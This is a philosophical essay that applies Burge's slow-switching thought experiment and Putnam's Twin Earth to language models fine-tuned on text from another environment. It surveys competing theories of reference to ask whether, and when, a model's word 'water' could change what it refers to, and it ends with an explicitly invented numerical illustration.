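# Slow switching in language models: when fine-tuning on another environment's text changes what words mean

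## What is slow switching, and how does it carry over to a language model?

Slow switching is a thought experiment in the philosophy of language and mind. A person moves, without noticing, to a place where everyone uses a familiar word for a different thing. After enough time, the word comes to mean that different thing when the person uses it too, though the person feels no difference. The philosopher Tyler Burge proposed the case in 1988, and philosophers have since used it mainly to ask whether people can know what they are thinking.

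Something similar could happen to a language model. Developers train a model on a large body of text, and often train it again later on a smaller body chosen for a particular purpose. If the later text came from a place where "water" stood for another liquid, would the model's word "water" come to stand for that liquid? To make sense of this question, we need an older argument by Hilary Putnam about what gives a word its meaning.

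### Twin Earth

In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that resembles Earth in nearly every respect, including that some of its people speak English. The liquid they call "water" has a long and complicated chemical formula, which Putnam shortened to XYZ, instead of H₂O. XYZ (or "twin water") tastes like water, quenches thirst, fills the lakes and falls as rain. At normal temperatures and pressures, nobody can tell it from H₂O.

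A spaceship crew from Earth would at first assume that "water" meant the same thing on both planets, and would correct themselves once they had done the chemistry. This is unremarkable, since two communities can easily use one word for two things. Putnam then moved the story back to 1750, when nobody on either planet could have done the chemistry. He imagined a typical English speaker on Earth, Oscar₁, and a counterpart on Twin Earth, Oscar₂, who were exact duplicates in appearance, feelings, thoughts and interior monologue. He argued that Oscar₁'s word still applied to H₂O and Oscar₂'s to XYZ, just as they would in 1950. He concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head", since what goes on inside a speaker does not settle what the speaker's word applies to.

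Putnam argued that the word "water" did not cover XYZ even in 1750, when an Earth speaker would have called a glass of it "water". He based this on how people explain a word for a substance. Someone points at a sample and says "this is water", and the word then applies to whatever is the same liquid as most of what the speaker's community has called "water". Whether two samples are the same liquid is a scientific question that may take a long time to answer. On this account, the speaker of 1750 would have been wrong about the glass, and it would have taken about fifty years for anyone to find out. When chemists worked out what water was made of, they learned something about water without changing the word's meaning.

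Putnam also gave cases in which other people help determine what a speaker's word means. He could not tell an elm from a beech and had the same idea of both, yet his word "elm" applied only to elms, just as it did when anyone else used it. Philosophers call this deference, in which a speaker uses a word to mean whatever the community, or its experts, mean by it.

### From words to thoughts

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extended Putnam's conclusion from words to thoughts. In his example, a patient has many true beliefs about his arthritis and one false one, that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and he gives the belief up. Burge then imagines the same patient, with the same body, the same aches and the same history of words heard and spoken up to the moment he tells his doctor about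 the thigh, but in a community where doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments. Burge concludes that this second patient has no thoughts about arthritis, because nobody around him has that notion and it is hard to see where he could have picked it up. He is thinking about a broader ailment, which can occur in a thigh.

The contents of the patient's thoughts differed even though everything inside him stayed the same. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* attributes the strength of such cases to the ordinary fact that people can think about a thing without knowing everything about its nature.

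Externalism is the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Content that depends on the environment in this way is called wide content. Many philosophers also believe in narrow content, which internal states alone determine and which the two Oscars would share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) describes one proposal that treats narrow content as a function that takes an environment as input and gives wide content as output. Both Oscars would have the same function for "water", which would give H₂O when the input is Earth and XYZ when it is Twin Earth.

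Not everyone accepts externalism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*, Tim Crane objected that Burge's two patients have all the same dispositions to behave and so have the same thoughts, and experimental philosophers who tested similar cases got conflicting intuitions. On Crane's view, moving a person to a new community would not by itself change any of their thoughts, so only externalists have a slow switch to explain.

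### The traveler

Unlike the original Twin Earth case, which compares two people at one time, the switching case follows one person through time. *Externalism and Knowledge of Content* (Gibbons, 1996) describes a man who is transported to Twin Earth one night while he sleeps. He wakes in a place that looks just like the one where he fell asleep, and he has no idea that anything has happened. When he points at some XYZ and says "That's water," what he says is false, because his word still refers to H₂O.

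He stays for several years, drinking and washing in XYZ and talking about it with people whose word "water" has always referred to it. Then he points at some XYZ again and says "That's water". Gibbons holds that this time he is right. The words and the liquid are the same as before, but his word "water" now refers to XYZ.

The meaning of his word "water" doesn't change right away because, on the first morning, everything that could have given the word its reference is on Earth, including the liquid he learned it from and the people he learned it with. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge held that a sudden move would not typically change the contents of a person's thoughts immediately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the man then gradually forms a habit of using "water" around XYZ and of using it to talk about XYZ with people on Twin Earth.

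Boghossian (1989), in *Content and Self-Knowledge*, wrote that most externalists agree that anyone who stays long enough acquires the local concepts, which may either displace the old ones or join them. They don't agree on how long this takes, and Gibbons's "several years" is not based on any measurement. Jane Heal, whose discussion the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* summarizes, pointed out that a traveler asked in the first days what he meant by "water" would mention both last week's bath and the glass in front of him, although the bath held H₂O and the glass holds XYZ. Heal asked under what conditions a switch counts as complete, a question missing from most of the literature.

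The traveler cannot help settle the question, because he would have "no signs of the differences in his thoughts", as Burge puts it in a line quoted in the course handout *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* (2004). Boghossian built an argument against self-knowledge on this.

### The model

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe language models as systems that capture the statistical distribution of word sequences in a collection of texts and can then generate new text from it. Concretely, a model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn a stretch of text into probabilities for the next word. (Strictly, the unit is a token, which may be only part of a word.) During training, a program feeds the model real text and adjusts the weights so that the words that actually came next become a little more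 probable. If θ stands for the weights and x₁, x₂, … for the words of the text, training lowers the quantity

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

by one small adjustment, or step, after another. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest round, on general text. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and, in its simplest form, continues the same procedure on a smaller body of chosen text. Developers then usually freeze the weights and put the model into use. A saved copy of the weights from any moment of training is a checkpoint.

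Suppose a developer pretrains a model on text that people on Earth wrote about Earth, then fine-tunes it on text that people on Twin Earth wrote about Twin Earth. The text has no labels showing which planet it came from. When the fine-tuned model writes a sentence containing "water", does the word refer to H₂O or to XYZ?

The closest published case is in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers 2024), which imagines two physically identical thinkers, one on each planet, with no senses and only language as input and output. The one on Earth refers to H₂O and the other to XYZ. Chalmers adds that a language model's surroundings could well help determine what its words refer to in the same way, if they refer to anything at all. Whether they do is contested. Like the two Oscars, Chalmers's thinkers have had only one environment each, whereas the fine-tuned model, like the traveler,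 has had two in succession. Any conclusion about the model therefore has to be inferred from what philosophers have said separately about travelers and about models.

The case comes in two versions, and they behave quite differently.

In the matching-text case, which corresponds to Putnam's 1750, nothing in the Twin Earth text distinguishes it from Earth text. The fine-tuning text might consist of recipes, weather reports and sea stories that someone on Earth could have written word for word. The quantity L depends only on the words, so the adjustments do too. Suppose a second developer starts from the same pretrained checkpoint and fine-tunes on the same sentences in the same order, except that people on Earth wrote them. If the two runs also share their random settings, the two models end up with identical weights, and no test of their outputs or inspection of their internals could tell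 them apart. The weights do change during this fine-tuning, as they would with further training on any text, but the changes carry no information about whether the writers' liquid was H₂O or XYZ. If one model's "water" nonetheless refers to XYZ and the other's to H₂O, the difference is due entirely to where the text came from.

Suppose the pretraining text covered chemistry but the fine-tuning recipes and sea stories do not. The model may well produce "Water is H₂O" both before and after fine-tuning. The sentence is true before fine-tuning but false after a complete switch, because "water" then refers to XYZ. The traveler's sentence changed in the opposite direction, from false to true, without his noticing.

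In the differing-text case, the Twin Earth text makes different claims, for example that water is XYZ. This corresponds to Putnam's 1950, when both planets have chemistry textbooks. A model that used to give "H₂O" a high probability after "water is" now trains on many sentences ending in "XYZ", and its weights shift to make "XYZ" more likely. In this case training does provide information about the liquid, and a simple question to the model would reveal it.

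It is less clear what the model's word refers to when it gives the new answer. The word may still refer to H₂O, in which case fine-tuning has taught the model a falsehood about H₂O. Or it may now refer to XYZ, in which case the model has learned a truth about XYZ. The output is the same either way. Chemists on Earth came to accept new sentences about water while still talking about the same substance, so a change in a model's sentences cannot by itself show that its words have changed reference. Likewise, in the matching-text case, unchanged sentences cannot show that the reference has stayed the same.

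So the two versions test different things. Anyone who thinks a change of reference must leave some mark inside the system has to deny that the matching-text model ever switches. The differing-text case is closer to what developers do, since they seldom fine-tune on text that could have come from the original training data, and the text provides some evidence of the change. A traveler who opened a Twin Earth chemistry book would be startled and would compare it with what he had learned at school. Training includes no such comparison. It makes "XYZ" more probable and moves to the next word, so the change could go unnoticed even in this case.

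### Where the comparison strains

During his stay, the traveler builds up contact both with XYZ and with people who talk about it. The model gets only the second kind of contact, and only in writing. Mandelkern and Linzen think a speaker can refer to something without direct contact with it. They imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with a text screen as his only link to the outside. They argue that he can still refer to the mathematician Peano, because the words on his screen have a history that leads back to Peano. Burge's arthritis patients support this view, since the only difference between them is how other people use the word. But these cases show at most that text and talk can give a word its reference. A switch requires more, because the new text has to replace a reference the word already has.

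The traveler also learns and speaks at the same time, for as long as he lives on Twin Earth. But a model's training ends before people use it, and nothing they write to it changes its frozen weights. Its users also need not live where the fine-tuning text came from, since a developer could fine-tune the model on Twin Earth text and release it on Earth.

Training steps are the natural unit for timing a slow switch in a language model, since fine-tuning may take only an afternoon. Researchers already date changes in behavior this way. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) uses a model's checkpoints to locate the stretch of pretraining in which control of its answers shifts from the closest example in the prompt to the value the prompt requests. The order of events in pretraining did not carry over to direct fine-tuning on the task, which is a reason not to assume that fine-tuning works like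 a shorter pretraining. In the matching-text case, though, behavior does not change, so it cannot be used to date the switch.

The proportion of exposure to Twin Earth also differs. A man who moves there at thirty and stays five years has spent a seventh of his life there. If a model is pretrained on, say, a trillion words and fine-tuned on a billion from Twin Earth, about a thousandth of its text comes from Twin Earth. Whether that share matters, or only the fact that the Twin Earth text came last, depends on what fixes reference.

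At which step of fine-tuning, if any, does the meaning of the model's word "water" change? And if it does, what can the model know about the change?

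## Does a language model's word have a reference that could switch?

A word can change its reference only if it has one. Externalists take for granted that the traveler's words refer, since he spoke English for years before he left Earth. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model's words refer, and some of those who deny it are externalists.

The dispute is mainly about what a model's words refer to. The philosopher Saul Kripke distinguished what a word refers to from what a speaker uses it to refer to on a particular occasion. On the traveler's first morning on Twin Earth, his word "water" still refers to H₂O, but if he says "The water in this glass is cold", he is clearly talking about the XYZ in front of him. What a speaker refers to depends on what the speaker has in mind, so asking what a model refers to means first asking whether it has a mind. Most of the literature sets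 that question aside and asks about the model's words, which is enough for the switching case.

### Strings with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen begin with a tempting argument that a language model's words do not refer. The model takes in only strings of symbols, and the shapes and order of symbols do not determine what they stand for. So nothing the model learns from them could connect its words to the world.

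To answer this question, they compare two ways of producing the same sentence. In one, ants wandering across the sand at a picnic happen to leave a trail that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the other, Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same words. Luke has said something false, since Gödel proved incompleteness. The ants haven't said anything, though a passer-by could read something into their trail.

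Suppose that all Luke knows of Peano comes from an article containing only that false sentence. He has never met Peano, and the one substantive thing he believes about him is true of Gödel instead. His message is still a mistake about Peano, so his word must refer to Peano. On this account, Luke differs from the ants because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

A model trained on the same article receives the same string with the same history. If that history is enough for Luke's word to refer, the model's lack of experience and knowledge doesn't prevent its word from referring too.

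Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that models' words refer. They say the central question is whether a model belongs to a speech community, as Luke does. They point out that chatbots converse in ordinary ways, which counts in favor of membership. But membership might require an implicit intention to use words as the community does, the kind a small child has without being able to describe it. They leave open whether models can have such an intention.

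If a model can be a member of a linguistic community, its words could switch reference, and whether they do depends on which community the fine-tuned model belongs to. Mandelkern and Linzen accept in a note that a model may belong to many communities at once, because its training text is so varied, and that this could make its reference quite indeterminate. This hardly matters for "water" when all the text comes from Earth, where nearly everyone uses the word for the same liquid. But if the text comes from two planets, the word may not definitely refer to either liquid during part of the fine-tuning, or for an indefinite period afterwards.

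### Borrowing a word without intending to

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, tries to settle what Mandelkern and Linzen left open. He starts from Kripke's account of names, in which people first fix a name's reference, either by pointing at something and naming it or by giving a description. Other people then pick up the name, and its reference passes along a chain of speakers. Kripke thought that a person who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from, so someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has not joined the chain.

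A text-only model cannot point at anything, so if its word "water" refers, people fixed the word's reference and the model borrowed it from them. But Koch assumes that models have no mental states, which would mean that they cannot intend to borrow a reference. He avoids this problem by asking when a borrower needs that intention and what purpose the intention serves.

Once people have learned a name, they use it more or less automatically, without forming a new intention each time to mean what their teachers meant. Koch concludes that later uses keep their reference as long as the speaker does not decide to use the name differently. A system without intentions meets this condition because it cannot make such a decision.

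Learning a name takes more than reusing its sound, since someone could produce the same sound by chance. Something has to make the learner's later uses continue the earlier ones, and in people this is the intention to keep the name's reference. On Koch's reading, Kripke required this intention to exclude cases like that of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, and any other mechanism that excludes such cases would do as well. Training is such a mechanism, because it shapes the model to use words as its training text uses them, and the model cannot set out to use them differently. Kripke held that words for substances, such as "gold", pass between speakers much as names do, so Koch extends the argument to "water".

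Critics have disputed the idea that a model uses words in "just the same way" as its training text. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls Koch's strategy needlessly controversial and objects that networks build up statistical representations of words, which does not seem to be how people learn them. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, replies that he was describing what engineers build models to do, however the models work internally. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's uses of names connect to human chains of communication, though it allows that the outputs can have meaning and truth-value through the intentions behind the system's design.

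Koch's reply to Green seems adequate, since two people with very different memories can both carry on a naming practice. The two-planet case raises a different problem. Training makes the model continue the naming practice in its data, but the fine-tuned model's data contains two practices that share a spelling. Koch concedes that it is a contingent fact that today's models continue human usage, and that someone could train a system to deviate from it. But fine-tuning on Twin Earth text is not training of that kind, because writers on Twin Earth use their own word correctly. Koch's account therefore allows the reference to switch, but only if fine-tuning counts as borrowing the word afresh. If it counts as further use of a word the model already has, the old reference stays. Theories of reference disagree about which it is.

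### What a history leaves unexplained

Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, doubts that a word's history alone can give it a reference, even when people use the word. He reads Kripke as making the speaker's intention essential to a name's reference, so the rest of Kripke's account can't be kept without it. But his main objection doesn't depend on Kripke.

It uses a theory on which every "why" question asks why one thing happened rather than another, and a good answer cites a difference between them. For example, the disease paresis develops only from untreated syphilis. If someone asks why John got paresis when José and Maryan did not, "He had untreated syphilis and they didn't" is a good answer, even though only about one in ten people with untreated syphilis develop paresis.

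Ostertag asks the same kind of question about words. "Water" refers to H₂O on Earth, and not to XYZ, because H₂O figures in the history of the word there and XYZ does not. But that history cannot explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, since everyone who ever pointed at a sample of water also pointed at oxygen. Appealing to chemists helps less than one might expect, because their own use varies. A chemist who asks for a warm water bath uses the word more loosely than one who is running a study sensitive to isotopes.

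The objection works against the claim that history alone is enough. It is weaker against Koch, who could answer that the people who fixed the word already had a liquid in mind, so the model inherits a word with that question settled. Ostertag accepts that nothing in principle stops models' words from referring if models have referential intentions or if reference does not require deference, but he doubts that either condition holds.

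He also grants the contrast between H₂O and XYZ that Twin Earth cases need. The word's history distinguishes the two liquids for an Earth speaker, but no longer does so for the fine-tuned model, because both liquids are now part of its word's history, just as H₂O and oxygen are both part of ours. Even someone who thinks that history is enough for Luke therefore needs something more specific to explain a switch, such as how much of the text came from each planet or which part of the history counts.

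### Models as libraries

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) examines the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are a cultural technology, like the library or the printing press. Such technologies pass on what people have written and have no beliefs or intentions of their own. A photocopied page about Shakespeare still refers to Shakespeare, even if the page fell into the copier by accident. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative reference. The copy refers to Shakespeare because it is causally linked to an original that somebody wrote and meant.

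Models mostly write sentences that nobody has written before, which seems to be a problem for the comparison. Lederman and Mahowald respond with a simple program that takes a sentence and swaps each name for another name from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is new and false, but it is meaningful because its words come from originals and the program reliably preserves their structure. Lederman and Mahowald argue that modern models do something similar on a larger scale, since they produce intelligible text when trained on intelligible text and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

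On the library view, the switching question is a real question about copying. The crudest model that Lederman and Mahowald discuss picks single words at random from its data and copies them. Each "water" it prints refers to whatever the original "water" referred to. If one in a thousand of the originals came from Twin Earth, about one in a thousand of the copies would refer to XYZ. More Twin Earth text would raise the proportion, and no single step would count as the switch. But a neural network doesn't draw from a store of originals. Text from both planets adjusts the same weights, so any "water" it prints derives from all the originals together, and the library view needs a further rule to settle what such a word refers to.

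Lederman and Mahowald raise a problem for the view themselves. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts about the person using that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him before, so GPT-4 had no earlier use to copy.

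Lederman and Mahowald look for human attitudes that might supply the missing reference, including those of the model's makers, the person who wrote the prompt and the reader, and find difficulties with each. For instance, a randomly generated prompt could have produced the same answer, with no prompter to intend anything. A simpler explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre. Some philosophers hold that a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behavior well. On that theory, cases like Marion Starlight are evidence that models have them. The evidence is modest, and Lederman and Mahowald say it would take much more work to establish how reliably models do this.

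If they are right about intentions, the model meets Ostertag's condition and is much more like the traveler. It could then use "water" to refer to something that its word does not stand for, as the traveler does on the first morning.

### No intentions, no meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have meaning on an occasion only if they are produced with suitable intentions, and that models have no such intentions. They accept that people can refer to things whose nature they do not know, but a speaker still has to be using one community's conventions rather than another's. When a woman named Sita says "There is something in the boot", she may be talking about footwear, as a Canadian would, or about the back of a car, as a Briton might. The words sound the same either way, and her intention helps to settle which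 variety of English she is speaking. The same problem arises for "water" on two planets, so anyone who thinks that a community gives a model's words their reference has to say what selects the community.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow these intentions to be implicit, meaning that a speaker's concept of a thing explains her use of the word. They argue that models lack even implicit intentions, partly because a model represents "bat" by the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the text is about animals or baseball. This is true of the vector that enters the network, but later layers combine it with information from the surrounding words. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, points out that models can tell Paris, France, from Paris, Texas, and attributes this to context-sensitive computation. In the matching-text case, however, the surrounding words cannot determine which liquid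 is meant.

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the fine-tuned model's word has no reference to switch. The model's outputs have only what they call ersatz meaning, which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text. Readers should then choose the interpretation that will teach them most. If the model writes "Water is XYZ", a reader who knows where the fine-tuning text came from should take the sentence to be about twin water, since it would otherwise be false. Another reader could take it to be about H₂O without misunderstanding it, because the sentence has no meaning of its own. Any change in ersatz meaning happens when readers start to interpret the text differently, not at a particular step of training.

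Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. A model trained on English* text would plausibly end up with the same weights as one trained on English. This extends the matching-text case to a whole language. They use it to argue against Lederman and Mahowald's claim that models are sensitive to intelligibility. But English* is intelligible to its speakers, so the example changes what the text means without changing whether it is intelligible.

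An externalist can accept that models with identical weights refer to different things, since Putnam's two Oscars were identical inside but referred to different liquids. Søgaard (2025), however, in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, criticizes the view that only models trained on human feedback can refer. He calls it absurd that one copy of a model should have semantic understanding and an identical copy lack it because of their histories. The matching-text case is milder, because both models' words refer, but to different liquids.

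### Only people refer

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject the externalist picture for people as well. In their view people, not words, refer to things, and a word works more like an instruction to the mind of whoever hears or reads it. Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader the same kind of data, and the difference is in what the reader's mind does with it. They add that causal histories suit only a narrow class of words. It is hard to say what "democracy" would trace back to, or what place "here" would pick out when a model writes it.

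On this view, neither the model's word nor the traveler's ever switches reference. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept that the traveler's word switches while denying that the model's does.

Baggio and Murphy nevertheless want people to be able to check whether a model's output is true, and they worry about leaving this to competing interpretations. So they suggest that the output is about whatever the same claims would be about if humans had made them. With two planets, it is unclear which humans this means. "Water is XYZ" would be false if people on Earth said it but true if people on Twin Earth did, so anyone checking the fine-tuned model's chemistry would first have to choose between the two groups.

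## If a word's causal history fixes its reference, when does fine-tuning change it?

Suppose that a model's words refer because of their causal history. After fine-tuning, the history of the model's word "water" leads back to H₂O through the pretraining text and to XYZ through the fine-tuning text. Philosophers who explain reference by causal history disagree about which part of the history matters, and therefore about when a word's reference can change without anyone intending it. They developed their theories for human speakers, mostly with names as examples, so applying them to the model takes some inference.

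### Kripke's chain and the name "Madagascar"

In *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference*, Koch and Wiegmann (2021) take Kripke to hold that a word passed from speaker to speaker keeps its reference unless someone decides to use it for something else, as when someone names an aardvark "Napoleon". The traveler means to go on using "water" as he always has, so on this reading his word would still refer to H₂O after fifty years of drinking XYZ, and slow switching would never happen.

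The philosopher Gareth Evans objected in 1973 that words do change their reference by accident. His best-known example is "Madagascar". As Noonan, in *The Problem of Reference Change*, tells the story, this was originally a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo picked it up, meant to use it as the local people did, and mistakenly applied it to the island. Everyone after him meant to follow earlier use too. If reference simply followed the chain back, people who say "Madagascar" today would be talking about a piece of the mainland, and they clearly aren't. (The real history is messier. The philosopher John Burgess, in *Madagascar revisited* (2014), dates the decisive shift to the 16th century, long after Polo.)

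Kripke replied in a discussion published in 1974, using his distinction between what a word refers to and what a speaker uses it to refer to. Suppose someone sees Jones raking leaves, mistakes him for Smith and says "Smith is raking leaves". The speaker has a general intention to use the name for Smith and a specific intention to talk about the man in view, and wrongly believes that both pick out the same person. If a whole community keeps making the same mistake, Kripke suggested, the specific intention becomes habitual and overrides the general one. From then on, it is wrong to trace the word back to before the shift. He thought this would be the exception, because people who use a name for different things can't communicate, which gives them a strong reason to keep its reference fixed. He admitted that this was vague, but he had only claimed to offer a picture of reference, not a theory.

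Kripke's reply would allow the traveler's word to switch, since the traveler talks about the XYZ in front of him every day until this becomes a habit. The reply doesn't work for a text-only model. The model never has anything in view, so even if it can have intentions, it has no mistaken specific intention that could become habitual. The Twin Earth writers don't make a mistake either, because they use their own word correctly.

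The model's only contact with either liquid is through what others have written, and fine-tuning only changes whose writing it learns from. So the model is more like someone who reads a box of letters about a man named Louis, then a box about another Louis, and takes them for one man, than like the sailors who called the island "Madagascar". Michaelson (2022), in *The Vagaries of Reference*, calls these fusion cases and leaves open how to treat them. Both chains are intact, and each leads back to the right man. Kripke explains how a chain preserves reference, but not which chain a word belongs to after a speaker has merged two.

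### False text or foreign text

Kripke also gave an example in which reference does not shift. A speaker's only belief about Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but in the example Gödel stole the proof from a man named Schmidt. Kripke held that the speaker's word "Gödel" still refers to Gödel, even though the belief is true of Schmidt instead. Noonan asks why "Gödel" keeps its reference here when "Madagascar" lost its original one. The same question arises in the differing-text case, where the model has either picked up a falsehood about H₂O, as with Gödel, or started to talk about XYZ, as with Madagascar.

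Burgess answers, as Noonan reports it, that the later users of "Madagascar" were acquainted with the island, directly or through other people, whereas the speaker in the Gödel story has no such link to Schmidt. Suppose one developer fine-tunes the model on Twin Earth chemistry books, and another fine-tunes it on the same sentences, written on Earth by hoaxers who made XYZ up. If the two runs are otherwise the same, they produce the same weights. On Burgess's account, though, the chemists' text makes a switch possible, because they had handled XYZ and their text links the model to it indirectly. The hoaxers had handled only H₂O, so their text just makes the model wrong about water.

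Noonan argues that acquaintance is not essential, because speakers could shift a name to something they know only by description if their intention to talk about it outweighed their intention to follow earlier use. He thinks this normally doesn't happen in the Gödel case because speakers see themselves as members of a community and intend to conform to its use. Such an intention would not settle what the model's words refer to, even if the model could have one, because conforming to use on Earth and conforming to use on Twin Earth would give different referents.

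### The first text or the latest

Koch holds that training takes the place of a borrower's intention, and that pretraining matters most for acquiring language. In the later stages he describes, developers train the model to follow instructions and adjust it using human feedback. If all fine-tuning were like that, the model would only be continuing to use words it had already borrowed, and those words would keep their original reference.

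Fine-tuning on Twin Earth text lowers the same quantity L as pretraining, by the same kind of adjustment, and only the text has changed. So whatever makes pretraining count as borrowing from writers on Earth should make this fine-tuning count as borrowing from writers on Twin Earth. Evans made a similar point about people. He held that the processes that give words meaning operate all the time, with no separate mechanism for preserving that meaning. This is true of a model in training, because the program has no separate procedure for keeping the words the model has already learned. It could be disputed for people, since a child learning a word seems to be doing something different from an adult using it.

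So Koch's mechanism doesn't favor the first text, or simply the latest one. Each training step pulls the model's use of the word toward that step's text, but fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, and the model still relies on them for most of what it can do with the word. To find out when fine-tuning changes the reference, we need a theory of how much the pretraining text and the fine-tuning text each contribute to fixing it.

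### The dominant source

Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the information speakers associate with it, even if that information is false of the source. He imagined an impostor taking Napoleon's place. If this had happened while Napoleon was still an unknown officer, and the impostor had then risen to power, our name "Napoleon" would refer to the impostor. If it had happened only shortly before Waterloo, the name would refer to the original man, who had risen to power himself, and we would say that Napoleon did not fight at Waterloo.

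In a later book, which Koch and Wiegmann summarize, Evans described what happens to a name when one thing replaces another and nobody notices. At first the name still refers to the old thing. As information from the new one spreads, the name stops referring to either. It refers to the new thing only when almost all the information from the old one has disappeared. Information rarely disappears to that extent, because people remember it and pass it on.

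Evans thought of information as something in speakers' minds, but for a model, Koch suggests using stored statistics about which words occur near the name. The model's word then refers to the dominant source of the information that the writers of its training text associate with that word. This account applies even when the texts from Earth and Twin Earth match. The sentence "Water puts out fires" rests on experience with H₂O if written on Earth and with XYZ if written on Twin Earth. Fine-tuning on the Twin Earth sentence strengthens a pattern the model already had and gives that pattern a second source.

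Noonan objects that Evans explains what makes a source dominant only by appealing to how speakers would react if they learned the facts. In the first impostor story, for instance, we would go on calling the famous man Napoleon. A descriptivist, who thinks a name refers to whatever best fits the descriptions speakers associate with it, can use the same reactions to decide which descriptions matter most. The two theories would then always agree. Reactions are also awkward to use as a test for the model. Someone could tell it that its training text came from two planets and ask which liquid is water, but the answer might well depend on how they phrased the question, in which case neither source would be dominant.

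Koch and Wiegmann tested whether ordinary speakers agree with Evans about cases like the traveler's. They ran two experiments, each with 200 native English speakers who had first practiced judging whether a statement was true rather than merely believed. In the first experiment, a group from Earth lands on Twin Earth in 1750, and a woman named Mary points at a pond and says there is water in it. Only about 15% of participants judged this true. In one version of the story, the group then spends forty years drinking the liquid, washing in it and calling it "water"; in the other, they sleep for forty years. In both versions, Mary then repeats her statement about the pond.

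When the group had used the liquid, 32% of participants judged Mary's statement false on arrival but true forty years later. When the group had slept, only 2% did. In the second experiment, which used "salt", the figures were 47% and 9%. A follow-up to the salt experiment asked people who saw no change after forty years whether there would be one eventually, and 28% of them said yes. Altogether, 61% of the answers in the follow-up fitted Evans's view and 39% fitted Kripke's.

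This modestly supports Evans and suggests that use, rather than time, changes what a word refers to. Use is also a convenient measure for a model, because its exposure is easier to count in words than in hours. But Mary's group encountered a new substance without having new people to learn from, whereas the model only gets new text from new people. The experiments therefore don't show whether people would judge that the model's word had switched.

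### Devitt and the need for samples

The philosopher Michael Devitt thinks that people connect a name to its bearer, or ground it, not only when they introduce the name but each time they use it because of their contact with the bearer. Michaelson illustrates this with a simplified story about Diogo Dias, a Portuguese captain who came across the island of Madagascar around 1500. When Dias says "we have found Madagascar", he has one thought that refers to the mainland through the name and another that refers to the island through what he sees. This conflict weakens the old reference. If enough speakers keep having such thoughts, the name's reference becomes indeterminate for a while and then shifts to the island.

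On this theory, Polo himself could not have shifted the name, since he had never seen the island and had no other way to think about it. A text-only model is always in Polo's position, because it makes no new contact with either liquid however often it writes "water". A switch could still happen if the model borrowed groundings along with the word, because the writers on Twin Earth had seen and drunk XYZ. This seems to be in the spirit of the theory, since people who have never been to Madagascar can refer to it because others have.

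Jane Heal's account of when a switch is complete raises the same difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she concluded that the traveler has switched once the standard for what counts as water is set by specimens from his new environment that he remembers and can identify. The model has no specimens from either planet, so it would have to depend on those of the speakers it borrows the word from, as it did before fine-tuning.

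Michaelson compares Devitt's theory to a voting scheme in which older uses may count for less and uses based on perception for more. He notes that if older uses counted for much less, names would be unstable, but if they counted for only slightly less, Dias and his crew would still be misusing the name long after they had landed. He finds Evans's theory much the same in this respect. The model borrows all its uses from text and has none based on its own perception, so the main question is how much less the older text should count.

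### A count with invented figures

Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 10¹² tokens of Earth text and fine-tunes it on 10⁹ tokens of Twin Earth text, and "water" appears once in every 5,000 tokens of each. The model would train on 2 × 10⁸ Earth uses of the word and 2 × 10⁵ Twin Earth uses.

If every use counts equally, Earth's share after fine-tuning is

2 × 10⁸ / (2 × 10⁸ + 2 × 10⁵) ≈ 99.9%.

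Suppose instead that older uses lose influence. Each new use multiplies the influence of all earlier uses by 0.99999 and has the remaining 0.00001. Earth's share after n Twin Earth uses is then 0.99999ⁿ. For n = 200,000, this is about e⁻², or 13.5%. It falls to one half after about 69,300 uses, a little over a third of the way through fine-tuning.

| Twin Earth uses of "water" | Fine-tuning tokens | Earth's share if all uses count equally | Earth's share if older uses fade |
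|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 69,300 | 3.5 × 10⁸ | 99.97% | 50% |
| 200,000 | 10⁹ | 99.9% | 13.5% |
| 460,500 | 2.3 × 10⁹ | 99.8% | 1% |
| 200,000,000 | 10¹² | 50% | almost 0% |

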